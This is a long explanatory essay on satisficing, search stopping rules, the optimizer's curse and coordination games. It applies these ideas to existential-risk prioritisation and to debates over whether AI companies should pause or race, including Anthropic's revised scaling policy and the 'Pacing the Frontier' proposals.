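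Simon thought that chess players search in a similar way, looking for a move that leads to a clearly won position and stopping when they find one, rather than looking for the best move. He tried this on two middle-game positions. A sequence of sixteen moves allows about 10²⁴ variations, but he needed to examine fewer than 100.

In a 1956 sequel, Simon shifted his focus from the person choosing to the environment. Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, counts the structure of the environment among the most important factors in Simon's theory. Simon imagined a simple creature searching for scattered heaps of food. It doesn't need to rank the heaps. Its chance of survival depends on how common they are, how far it can see and how long it can go without eating, so a standard that works well where food is plentiful may be fatal where it is scarce.

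People usually summarize satisficing as settling for "good enough". According to *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), Simon later said "the best so far" was a better summary. Someone who takes the best option found so far has not rejected a better one that is still available.

### Turning down a better option

Philosophers also use "satisficing" in a different sense, to mean choosing the worse of two known options because it is good enough. Michael Slote started this debate in the 1980s, and in 1984 he presented satisficing as the radical view that people can rationally pick a worse option even when nothing counts against the better one. His examples include a person who declines a snack that would do them some good, and a house seller who accepts a fair price without trying for the highest.

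Philip Pettit replied in the same year. He accepted that people who don't know all their options can reasonably take the best one they know of, as long as it is good enough. But he thought that someone who can choose either of two options and knows which is better has no reason to take the worse one.

Tucker argues in *How to Think About Satisficing* that the two sides of this debate have partly been arguing about different things. He considers only people who know exactly what their options are and how they rank. Such a person may still have a good reason to take less than the best. A parent may choose what is best for their family over what is best for everyone, and a doctor may refuse to violate one patient's rights to help several others. Tucker calls this motivated submaximization, and most philosophers accept that it can be appropriate. A radical satisficer, by contrast, takes a worse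 option purely because they want a certain amount of good and no more.

Tucker thinks that nearly everyone who claims to defend satisficing, including Slote in his 1989 book, really defends motivated submaximization or something close to it. The most popular objection to radical satisficing is that people always have some reason to choose a better option, so they need a competing reason to choose a worse one. Tucker rejects this objection but knows of no successful argument for radical satisficing either, and calls this a stalemate.

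In 2006, Ben Bradley objected that satisficing consequentialism, the theory that an act is permissible if its results are good enough, permits what he called the gratuitous prevention of goodness. Suppose the theory sets the standard at 80 survivors, and 100 miners are about to walk out of a mine unharmed. The theory permits a bystander to trap 20 of them for no reason, because 80 still survive.

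Richard Yetter Chappell has tried to rescue the theory by applying the standard to effort instead of results. On his version, morality can require only a limited amount of willpower, but people must do the most good they can with the effort they make. The bystander therefore acted wrongly, because doing nothing would have saved 20 more people. Slater, in *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy*, argues that Chappell's version fails too.

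None of these objections applies to Simon's seller, who accepts $16,000 without knowing whether a better offer would have come. Bradley's bystander, by contrast, knows that 100 people would have survived. The objections concern a criterion of rightness and the choices of well-informed people, while Simon described a procedure for people who are still finding out what their options are.

The same distinction applies to a foundation that follows a prioritization rule. If it stopped looking after finding good projects, it is in the seller's position, and proof that better projects exist does not show that it acted unreasonably. But if somebody has named a better project that it could fund at the same cost, it needs a reason to refuse. For example, it might have promised its present grantees several years of support. If the foundation wants to do as much good as it can, already having good enough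 projects is not a reason to refuse.

### How long to keep looking

An aspiration level can be too high or too low. Simon showed how to calculate the best level when the seller knows how likely each offer is. Suppose one offer arrives each day for three days, each is equally likely to be any amount between $200,000 and $300,000, and the seller must accept the last. The last offer is worth $250,000 in expectation, so on the second day the seller should refuse anything lower. The seller then has an even chance of accepting the second offer, at an average of $275,000, and an even chance of waiting for the last, so refusing the first offer is worth $262,500 in expectation. The seller should therefore refuse anything below $262,500 on the first day. In general, the aspiration level should equal what the seller can expect by refusing and continuing to choose well.

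The calculation is even simpler when there is no deadline and each search costs the same. Suppose a foundation evaluates projects one by one, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100, and every evaluation costs c. If the best project so far is worth r, the next one has a probability of (100 − r)/100 of being better, and if it is better, the average improvement is (100 − r)/2. Another evaluation is therefore worthwhile as long as

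(100 − r)²/200 > c.

If each evaluation costs 2, the foundation should stop when it finds a project worth at least 80. On average, it will evaluate five projects at a total cost of 10 and choose one worth 90, for a net value of 80. The threshold falls to 60 if each evaluation costs 8 and rises to 90 if each costs 0.5.

This foundation almost always passes up a better project. If there are 1,000 projects, on average about 100 are better than the one it chooses, and it could work this out without evaluating any more projects. But finding one of those better projects would cost the foundation more than it would gain by switching.

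The best level in this example stays at 80 however long the search takes. A foundation that has evaluated 20 poor projects should not lower its standard just because the search has been long, since the next project is as promising as the first one was. But people who do not know the range of projects in advance should lower their standard if poor results suggest that good projects are rarer than they thought. This gives a reason for the level to move as it does in Simon's model.

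Learning that a better option exists can be a reason to search further. Suppose a critic proves that one project in every 500 is worth 300, but nobody can recognise these projects without a full evaluation. For a foundation holding a project worth 80, this adds (300 − 80)/500 = 0.44 to the expected gain from one more evaluation. That gain previously equalled the cost of the evaluation, so the foundation should now resume its search. Its aspiration level rises from 80 to about 82.

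A foundation holding a project worth 85 should not resume its search, even though it has learned that some projects are more than three times as good, because the extra chance of finding one is too small to justify the cost of searching. Resuming would be worthwhile only if the exceptional projects were more common or were worth more than about 524.

Neither foundation should drop its present project and fund another at random, because a random project is worth about 50 on average, even counting the exceptional ones. The news is relevant to whether to look further, and people can usually do that while continuing with what they have. A critic who shows that some projects are better than those Maxipok favours gives its followers a reason to search, but they also need to know roughly how common the better projects are, how much better they are, and how much effort they take to find.

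The seller in Simon's calculation needs practically complete knowledge of the probabilities of future offers, which Simon did not think people usually have. Without it, he thought, sellers start with a high price, watch what offers come in and adjust. He accepted that if people could measure the cost of finding new options, they could work out how long it is best to keep searching. His main point was that they generally cannot measure it, so they need a way to behave sensibly without that measurement.

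### Paying to find out

In the miners case, the rescuer should block a shaft only if they are more than 90% sure that the miners are in it. Suppose the rescuer can first lower a microphone into the mine to test which shaft the miners are in. The test is right 95% of the time, whichever shaft they are in, but the delay is as bad as losing 2 lives. A rescuer who starts with even odds and blocks the shaft that the test indicates will save 95 miners in expectation, which is equivalent to 93 after subtracting 2 for the delay. Blocking neither shaft saves 90, so the rescuer should use the test.

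If the test is right with probability a, using it and following the result saves 100a − 2 lives on average. This is more than the 90 saved by leaving both shafts open only if a is greater than 0.92. A rescuer who could get the result of a 91% accurate test without losing any lives should act on it, but should not give up 2 lives to get it. If the test is at most 90% accurate, the result is worthless on its own, because the rescuer would leave both shafts open whatever it was.

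Evidence that does not change the rescuer's choice can still change the value of a test. Suppose tapping has made the rescuer 80% sure that the miners are in shaft A, which is not enough to justify blocking it. If the 95% accurate test also points to A, the rescuer's confidence rises to almost 99%. If it points to B, the evidence conflicts, and the rescuer can block neither shaft and save 90. The test now saves 6.7 more lives on average, compared with 5 without the tapping. If using a test meant saving 2 fewer miners, it would still be worthwhile at any accuracy above about 77%.

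Two tests can also be useful together even if neither is useful alone. A rescuer who starts with even odds should ignore a single test that is 85% accurate. But two such tests with independent errors agree about 75% of the time, and when they agree they are right 97% of the time. A rescuer who acts only when they agree saves 95.2 miners in expectation. Even if running each test loses 2 lives, the expected number saved is 91.2, which is still more than the 90 saved without testing.

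If a foundation is considering whether to study an alternative to its present rule, and asks of each proposed study whether that study alone could change its mind, it may reject all of them even though a series of studies would be worth the cost. But a study wastes money if no possible result, even combined with later ones, would change what the foundation does.

### Equal shares and optimal portfolios

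Simple rules can save time and effort. As with the fire alarm, they can also lead to better decisions than a more sophisticated method would, even when that method takes no time or effort to use.

One of the best-known examples comes from finance. In the 1950s Harry Markowitz worked out how to divide money among investments to get the highest average return for a given amount of risk. The method is optimal if the investor knows each investment's average return, how much that return varies, and how it moves with the returns of the others. Investors have to estimate these numbers from past data, and for 25 investments they need 25 averages, 25 variances and 300 covariances.

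DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared this method with dividing the money equally, a rule known as 1/N. They tested 14 models, including several designed to reduce the effect of estimation errors, on seven financial datasets. They chose each model's portfolio using only past data and judged it on the returns that followed. No model was consistently better than equal division on any of three measures: the return relative to the risk taken, the risk-free return an investor would accept instead of the portfolio, and the amount of trading required.

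They also calculated how much data the basic optimizing model would need to beat equal division. With figures typical of the US stock market, it would need more than 3,000 months of data for 25 investments and more than 6,000 months for 50, while investors typically use 120 months.

Equal division can do better because an estimate's error comes from both bias and variance. Bias is how far off the estimate would be on average over many samples, and variance measures how much it varies from one sample to the next. The expected squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance. A rule that ignores the data, such as equal division, can have a large bias but has no variance, while a method that fits the data closely tends to have a small bias but a large variance.

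For example, suppose that the true average monthly returns of a group of funds have a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, and that each fund's return has a standard deviation of 5 points from month to month. If investors know the overall average and assume that every fund matches it, their mean squared error is 0.2² = 0.04. If they instead use each fund's own average over the past 120 months, their estimates are unbiased, but the variance, and therefore the mean squared error, is 5²/120, or about 0.21, which is about five times as large. The funds' own averages become more accurate only after 625 months, or 52 years.

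The James-Stein estimator makes the same trade-off. It pulls all the clinics' results towards the target, which adds some bias but reduces variance by more. Equal division is the extreme case, since it treats every investment as identical.

### How far the result carries

Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist who studies simple rules, told a popular version of the portfolio story in which investors with fifty funds would have to wait until about the year 2500 to have any hope of gaining from the complicated method. Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, praises it as a story but finds the research behind it less clear-cut. The 500-year wait applies to one basic model under one set of market assumptions, not to every way of using data to choose a portfolio.

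According to Bowei Li's working paper on sample selection bias, the finding also prompted a trend of studies trying to build optimizing methods that beat equal division. Kritzman, Page and Turkington argued in 2010 that optimizers had done badly because their expected returns were estimated from short stretches of recent data, and that they do better with longer records or even rough but sensible assumptions. In China, economists have found a clear advantage for optimization when there are many investments to choose from, although trading costs wiped out nearly all of it except when the investor could not bet on prices falling. Researchers who repeated the original comparison in 2024 with different estimation and holding periods still could not beat equal division systematically. Equal division seems hard, but not impossible, to beat with little data.

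According to Artinger and colleagues, satisficing usually does worse than optimizing when people know all the options, outcomes and probabilities. It can do better when people can't list all the possible outcomes in advance, or when there are too many options for anyone to find the best one, as in chess. For these cases, Artinger and colleagues recommend testing rules against each other on data not used to design them.

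Investors can do this because they get new returns every month and agree on how to measure success. People who work on existential risk have no such record. They might test their rules on related questions, such as which safety methods will still work on next year's AI models, but a rule that does well on these could do badly at preventing catastrophes. So they cannot cite the portfolio results as evidence that Maxipok, or any other simple rule, is accurate in their field.

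The results do not support equal division among causes either. In the fund example, treating the funds equally is more accurate only because the true differences between them are small compared with the errors in measuring them. If the true averages had a standard deviation of 1 point instead of 0.2, assuming they were the same would give a mean squared error of 1, about five times that of using the funds' own records. Causes may differ in importance by far more than funds differ in returns.

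Equal division also requires a list, and there is no natural list of existential risks. A funder who divides money equally among AI, pandemics and nuclear war gives AI a third. If the funder instead lists misaligned AI, misuse of AI and AI-enabled concentration of power separately, AI gets three fifths.

The portfolio results still weaken the argument of a critic who shows only that a more complicated rule would do better if people knew the right inputs.

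### Why the best-looking option disappoints

An optimizing investor puts the most money into the investments with the highest estimated returns. Some of these are the best, but others rank high because the investor has overestimated them. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this problem the optimizer's curse in 2006.

Suppose two projects are both worth exactly 50, and an evaluation of either is equally likely to give 40 or 60. Each estimate is right on average. But a foundation that evaluates both and picks the one with the higher estimate will pick a project with an estimate of 60 three times out of four. The average estimate for the project it picks is 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 55, which is 5 more than the project is worth.

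The argument works for any number of options with unbiased estimates. The foundation chose the option with the highest estimate, so that estimate is at least as high as the one for the truly best option. On average, the estimate for the truly best option equals its true value, which is at least as high as the chosen option's true value. So on average, the estimate for the chosen option is at least as high as its true value.

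The disappointment grows with the number of options. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) calculated it for equally good options whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. On average, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations with three options and by 1.54 with ten. The disappointment is smaller when the options differ in true value. In a 2007 correction, Smith and Winkler reported that if three options are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations and the best option wins 73% of the time. If they are three standard deviations apart, the expected disappointment is 0.07 and the best option wins 98% of the time.

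Suppose a critic compares an established rule with ten alternatives and reports only the most promising one. Even if all ten are exactly as good as the established rule, the one reported will look better by about one and a half standard deviations. This can happen even when the critic is honest and careful. The foundation can protect itself by having someone evaluate the winner again with fresh evidence, because the new estimate played no part in choosing the winner and so will be right on average.

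Errors that affect all the options equally do less harm. If the evaluators in the two-project example always either overestimate both projects or underestimate both, the chosen project's estimate is right on average.

Someone affected by the curse may still be choosing well and only expecting too much from the result, as the statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026). If all the estimates are equally reliable and there was no reason beforehand to favour any option, the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice.

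The choice can go wrong when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose that projects of a certain type are worth 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. A speculative project has an estimate of 80, with a standard error of 20, and a well-studied one has an estimate of 65, with a standard error of 5. Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with what was known before the evaluation, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. If the values and the errors are normally distributed, the share of an estimate's distance from 50 that survives is

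10²/(10² + e²),

where e is the standard error. For the speculative project this is a fifth, so its corrected estimate is 50 + 30/5 = 56. For the well-studied one it is four fifths, which gives 50 + 15 × 4/5 = 62. The foundation should choose the well-studied project, even though the other looked better by 15 points.

Ben-Haim (2019) points out in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* that the difficulty with this remedy is knowing where to get the prior probabilities. If the foundation had assumed a standard deviation of 30 across projects instead of 10, the corrected estimates would have been about 71 and 65, and the speculative project would have ranked first.

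This problem was central to a dispute about existential risk in June 2026. In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, titotal (2026) simulated a researcher who estimates the probabilities of 100 possible threats to humanity and ranks them. The estimates were typically off by a factor of 100 in either direction. In the median run, the researcher overestimated the top threat by a factor of about 60,000. When half the threats were "grounded", with a typical error of only a factor of 10, the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one. In fact, the grounded threat was about four times as dangerous as the speculative one. titotal suggested that AI might have topped such rankings because of this kind of overestimation.

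Commenters objected that the choice of numbers explained the result. The model's true probabilities varied by a factor of about 100, while its errors spanned eight orders of magnitude. When titotal widened the first range and narrowed the second, the median overestimate fell to a little over 100 times. The starting assumptions also imply that only one threat in 100,000 has a probability above 1%, so nearly any estimate above 1% has to be a mistake. Someone persuaded by arguments specific to AI that it belongs to a more dangerous class of threats has no reason to accept that prior. titotal acknowledged that the model was hard to check because nobody can observe the true probabilities.

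Despite the objections to the numbers, people should still discount a high estimate more heavily when the evidence for it is thin. This applies to a critic's preferred alternative as much as to the risks that Maxipok's followers prioritise.

Another commenter, Jack_S, pointed out that great uncertainty is also a reason to investigate. In the example of the two projects, the foundation should fund the well-studied one for now. But finding out the exact value of the speculative project would be worth about 1.3 points, because there is a 25% chance that it is the better one. Finding out the exact value of the well-studied project would be worth only about 0.2. If the foundation can afford just one more study, it should study the speculative project.

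## Better outcomes that no single actor can reach

A foundation that finds a better project can fund it, but some better outcomes require several people to change what they do at the same time. They may all agree on which outcome is better even though none of them can do better by acting alone. The inference's second premise, that a better action is available, then holds for the group but not for any member.

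### The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma

In the stag hunt, a game from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, two hunters each decide whether to hunt stag or hare without knowing the other's choice. Catching a stag takes both of them. The table gives the payoff to one hunter.

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hunt hare | 3 | 3 |

If both hunters are in the habit of hunting hare, they get 3 each when they could get 4 each by hunting stag. But a hunter who switches alone gets nothing. Switching gains 1 if the other hunter switches too and loses 3 otherwise, so by the formula from the miners case, it is worthwhile only for a hunter who is more than 75% sure that the other will switch. A critic who tells one hunter that stag is better is giving bad advice. Bringing the two hunters together to agree on stag may solve the problem, because once each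 expects the other to hunt stag, neither gains by breaking the agreement.

Talking does not solve a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two crews fish the same lake, and each can fish lightly or heavily.

| | Other fishes lightly | Other fishes heavily |
|---|---|---|
| Fish lightly | 3 | 0 |
| Fish heavily | 4 | 1 |

Each crew gets 1 more by fishing heavily, whatever the other crew does. Both therefore fish heavily and get 1, although both would get 3 if they both fished lightly. Even if a crew is certain that the other will keep a promise to fish lightly, it does better by breaking its own.

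A fine for heavy fishing changes this, as long as the expected fine is greater than 1. A fine of 2 works only if inspectors catch more than half of violations, while a fine of 10 works if they catch more than a tenth.

The crews can sometimes keep fishing lightly without fines if they share the same lake every season and can see what the other did. Suppose each crew fishes lightly until the other cheats, and heavily ever after. Write δ for the probability that there will be another season. A crew that never cheats expects a total of 3/(1 − δ), and one that cheats at once expects 4 + δ/(1 − δ), so restraint is better if δ is greater than a third. If the crews take two seasons to notice cheating, δ has to be greater than about 58%. Such agreements are weakest when one side might win so decisively that there is no next season.

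### Second-best choices and ideal comparisons

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that if one of the conditions for an optimum cannot be met, meeting the other conditions is in general no longer desirable and may make things worse.

Suppose a monopolist makes a chemical. The first unit is worth about 100 to buyers, and each further unit is worth 1 less. Every unit costs 20 to make and does 30 worth of damage to a river, so only the first 50 units are worth making. Economists would normally recommend competition, which brings the price down to the producers' cost per unit, and a pollution tax of 30 per unit, which makes producers pay for the damage. The table shows output and the total benefit to society minus production costs and damage.

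| | No pollution tax | Pollution tax of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | 40 units, benefit 1,200 | 25 units, benefit 937.5 |
| Competition | 80 units, benefit 800 | 50 units, benefit 1,250 |

The two reforms together give the best result, but either one alone is worse than doing nothing. The monopolist was already holding output down to keep the price up, which also limited the pollution. The theorem implies that moving closer to the ideal in one respect may help or harm, so someone has to work out the effects of each partial reform.

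In 1969, Harold Demsetz similarly complained that economists too often compared an existing institution with an ideal one, which he called the "nirvana approach", and treated any shortfall as a reason for the government to step in. He was mainly criticizing Kenneth Arrow's argument that free markets invest too little in research. Demsetz wanted economists to compare real institutions with each other, since a government that stepped in to correct a market would have flaws of its own.

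One reply is that people need ideals to know where reform should lead. The economist Amartya Sen argued that knowing Everest is the highest mountain does not help anyone decide which of two other mountains is higher. The philosopher John Simmons answered in 2010 that someone who wants to reach the highest peak also needs to know which of the lower ones is on the way. The chemical example supports Simmons. A government that considered one reform at a time would reject both and stay at 1,200, while one that had worked out the ideal would know to introduce them together. But a government that cannot break up the monopoly should follow Demsetz and leave the tax alone.

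### Why a race can be worse for everyone

Employees of the companies that build the most capable AI models have described their situation as a problem of this kind. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 of them warned that AI capabilities could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. They added that every company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally.

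Suppose two companies are competing for a prize worth 100. The chance of a catastrophe is 30% if both race, 20% if only one does and 5% if both pause until they have better safeguards. The companies split the prize evenly if both race or both pause, and a company that races alone takes 80. If a catastrophe happens, neither company gets any of the prize and each loses D. The last three columns show a company's expected payoff for three values of D.

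| Company | Rival | Chance of catastrophe | D = 50 | D = 150 | D = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races | Races | 30% | 20 | −10 | −40 |
| Races | Pauses | 20% | 54 | 34 | 14 |
| Pauses | Races | 20% | 6 | −14 | −34 |
| Pauses | Pauses | 5% | 45 | 40 | 35 |

In all three columns, both companies do better if both pause than if both race. Each company's best choice depends on D. If D is below 110, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and each does better by racing, whatever the other does. If D is between 110 and 190, they are in a stag hunt, and a company should pause if it is confident enough that its rival will. If D is above 190, a company should pause even if its rival never does.

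The numbers are invented, and real evidence may justify only a wide range for each. But they help explain why people who agree that the race is dangerous give companies opposite advice. Some disagree about how much weight a company should give to a catastrophe, and others about whether one company can lower the risk by pausing alone. If the risk stays at 30% when only one company pauses, pausing alone is worse than racing no matter how large D is.

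### Anthropic's revised commitment

Anthropic gave a version of this second argument in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old version set out the safety measures each level of capability would require and committed Anthropic to pausing. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures.

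Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces this with two lists: measures the company expects to achieve whatever its competitors do, and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. The overall risk depends on several developers, so if one paused while the others continued without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

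This is an argument from the second best, and it could be right. Suppose a careful and a careless developer are equally likely to build the first dangerously powerful system, and the chance of catastrophe is 10% if the careful one builds it and 30% if the careless one does. The overall risk is then 20%. If the careful developer drops out and the careless one's risk doesn't change, the overall risk rises to 30%. Dropping out lowers the overall risk only if it brings the careless developer's risk below 20%.

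That could happen if the pause alarmed governments into acting, or if the careless developer had been relying on the careful one's work. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) makes the second point about countries, arguing that slowing AI development in the United States would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and less valuable algorithms to steal. The policy's argument leaves out these effects, so it shows how a lone pause could backfire but doesn't establish that it would.

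The critics were at least as concerned about trust. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees explaining more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like a sailor tied to the mast. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not.

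This criticism has force because players in a stag hunt cooperate only if they trust the others to do the same. If a company drops one promise to pause, its rivals have less reason to rely on the next. The revision reduced trust immediately, although the situation it was meant for had not arisen. In Anthropic's favour, a promise that a company no longer expects to keep also misleads its rivals, and withdrawing it openly is better than breaking it in a crisis.

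Anthropic kept some commitments to hold back. It promised to follow its industry-wide recommendations in some situations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) still has an appendix of such commitments. A conditional promise suits a prisoner's dilemma better than an unconditional one because it gives rivals a reason to hold back too. But if every company promises to pause once it is confident that the others are pausing, they can all keep racing without breaking their promises.

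A comment on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* suggests a way around this, modelled on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Companies and countries would pledge to shut down their AI programs only if a critical mass of others did so too. Nobody has to go first, and signatories give up little if too few others join. Once enough have joined, though, they are in the same position as the fishing crews and need a way to detect and punish cheating.

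### Proposals to slow down together

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, which do not yet exist. They did not ask their companies to stop. A government can provide this support on its own, but it is useful mainly as preparation for an agreement. One signatory commented that pacing has to be international to work, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

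In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), sorted his proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier* by who would have to act. A single company can give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and Anthropic committed to doing so. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He wrote that an extra year or two spent on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) could now greatly reduce the risk.

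Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably to the idea. Karpf also asked why the industry should be trusted to regulate itself, and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race. China dismissed the idea as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

On September 29, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Audits could help the companies check on one another, but a voluntary accord lacks the fines that the fishing crews needed.

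On November 30, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit the speed of AI development. The law would also target recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. Developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Amodei was also open to limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research. But he preferred to block the training and deployment of new models until developers had suitable safeguards, because this would reward them for making the technology safer.

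Anthropic will try a 14-day waiting period. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and used the delay to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors evidently did not treat a six-week delay as a disaster, though this is weak evidence about longer pauses.

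The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14-day waiting period almost laughably short. He supposed that Anthropic would lose control of its AI after six more generations of models, and that nobody would make any progress during the waiting periods. The waiting periods would then delay the loss of control by 6 × 14 = 84 days. On the same assumptions, periods of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei had said would make a large difference. In practice, both delays would be shorter, because researchers would keep working with older models while they waited.

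Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". No company can make the world pause, but Anthropic has just shown that a company can delay its own training. It could also adopt a 60-day waiting period immediately. So infeasibility is a poor objection to one company pausing. Amodei's other reasons are more relevant: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to think it couldn't be built safely.

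### What one company should do meanwhile

In late 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander started a dispute about what companies should do without a general agreement by arguing against a strategy he called "stop unilaterally, raise awareness" (SURA). In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he explained that his first choice was a mutual pause that included governments, and his second was a pause among the companies that care most about alignment.

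No company can do either alone, although it can press for both. Alexander also wanted to keep open a "plan C", which Vitalik Buterin describes in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). Under this plan, the careful companies would build very powerful AI as far ahead of everyone else as possible, use their lead to make it safer, and release it at the last moment before less careful rivals caught up. Buterin objected that this amounts to the same thing as openly racing to dominate.

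*Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker 2026), a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, makes the economic case for Alexander's side. Precautions are expensive, so companies can take them only if they have a lead over their rivals. If the leaders paused, the companies behind them would catch up, and companies would adopt riskier strategies.

Demsetz's complaint also applies here. Comparing today's race with an ideal worldwide pause is unfair, and so is comparing a messy pause by one company with an ideal version of plan C, in which the leader knows how far behind its rivals are, stops in time and uses its lead well. The rule "release at the last possible moment" gives a company no way to recognise that moment, just as "leave unless the alarm is false" gives people no way to tell whether the alarm is false.

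Supporters of SURA point out that a company can stop training new models, and an employee can resign and explain why. Häggström argues that anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, unconditionally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, puts the burden of proof on those who continue to build something that might kill everyone, though he thinks the practical differences between the two sides are smaller than they look. Supporters have to defend the claim that a lone pause would delay the catastrophe, which it would not do if a less careful company took over at the same speed.

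Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposed something between the two positions. A leading company would stop its capabilities research, define the pause in whatever way suited its own teams, and move staff to alignment and products. If others did not pause in response, it would resume training.

A company that pauses publicly can limit its losses by resuming if its rival does not follow. Where D is 150 in the companies' table, and assuming the rival will race unless the company pauses first, a public pause gains 50 if the rival follows and loses at most 4 if it does not. The pause is therefore worth trying if the chance of the rival following is above 4/54, or about 7%. Where D is 50, the threshold is 36%. In that case the rival would most like to race alone, but if it believes the company will resume, it has to choose between pausing together, which is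 worth 45 to it, and racing together, which is worth 20. The threat to resume works only if each company can tell what the other is doing.

Irving recognises that, to decide whether to resume, a company has to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its pause is influencing others, and that companies do not usually act on such evidence. Persuading a company to pause conditionally is therefore not necessarily easier than persuading it to stop outright. Still, the proposal comes closest to what Cotton-Barratt asked for in the dispute about Maxipok, because it specifies what a particular company should do and when it should stop doing it.

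Amodei relies on a different way of influencing rivals, which he calls a race to the top. When recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic therefore draws others into both the race to the top and the race to advance AI, which is not worthwhile if even the best safety practices are inadequate. He also noted that Amodei concedes a company can lead by example from second place.

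### Maxipok as common ground

The need for agreement gives people a reason to keep Maxipok even if a better rule exists. A commenter on MacAskill and Assadi's summary argued that Maxipok is easier to coordinate around because it does not seem to commit anyone to a particular future. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to lock in, or even on how to decide. The commenter feared that moving away from Maxipok would lead towards pivotal acts, in which one actor takes a drastic step that settles the outcome for everyone.

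Suppose two states can cooperate on a neutral plan that only prevents extinction, which is worth 3 to each, or on a partisan plan that also promotes one state's values, which is worth 8 to that state and −1 to the other. Without cooperation, both get 0. Either partisan plan has a total of 7, compared with 6 for the neutral plan, so the neutral plan is suboptimal for the group. But the state that a partisan plan disfavours would do better by refusing to cooperate. Tossing a coin to choose between the partisan plans would be worth 3.5 to each state in expectation, but the loser would then have a reason to back out, so the neutral plan is the only one that both would keep to.

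Several of MacAskill and Assadi's suggestions do not favour anyone's values. These include postponing irreversible decisions, requiring countries to reauthorise major treaties, and preventing a premature division of resources in space. States that distrust each other could support these for the same reason they could support preventing extinction, since each has something to fear from a future that the other locks in. The commenter's argument is therefore much weaker against trying to keep the decision open than against trying to lock in particular values.

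Maxipok is also less neutral than it seems, because it covers more than extinction and governments disagree about what would destroy humanity's potential. For example, a dictator's supporters might not see a permanent worldwide dictatorship as a catastrophe, even if everyone else did. Governments that all want humanity to survive can also disagree about how to ensure it. Amodei proposed his plan partly to avoid losing control of AI, but it also keeps American export controls on China, which gives Beijing a reason to see the plan as an attempt to stay ahead. The coordination argument therefore supports a narrower rule against causing human extinction more than it supports Maxipok.

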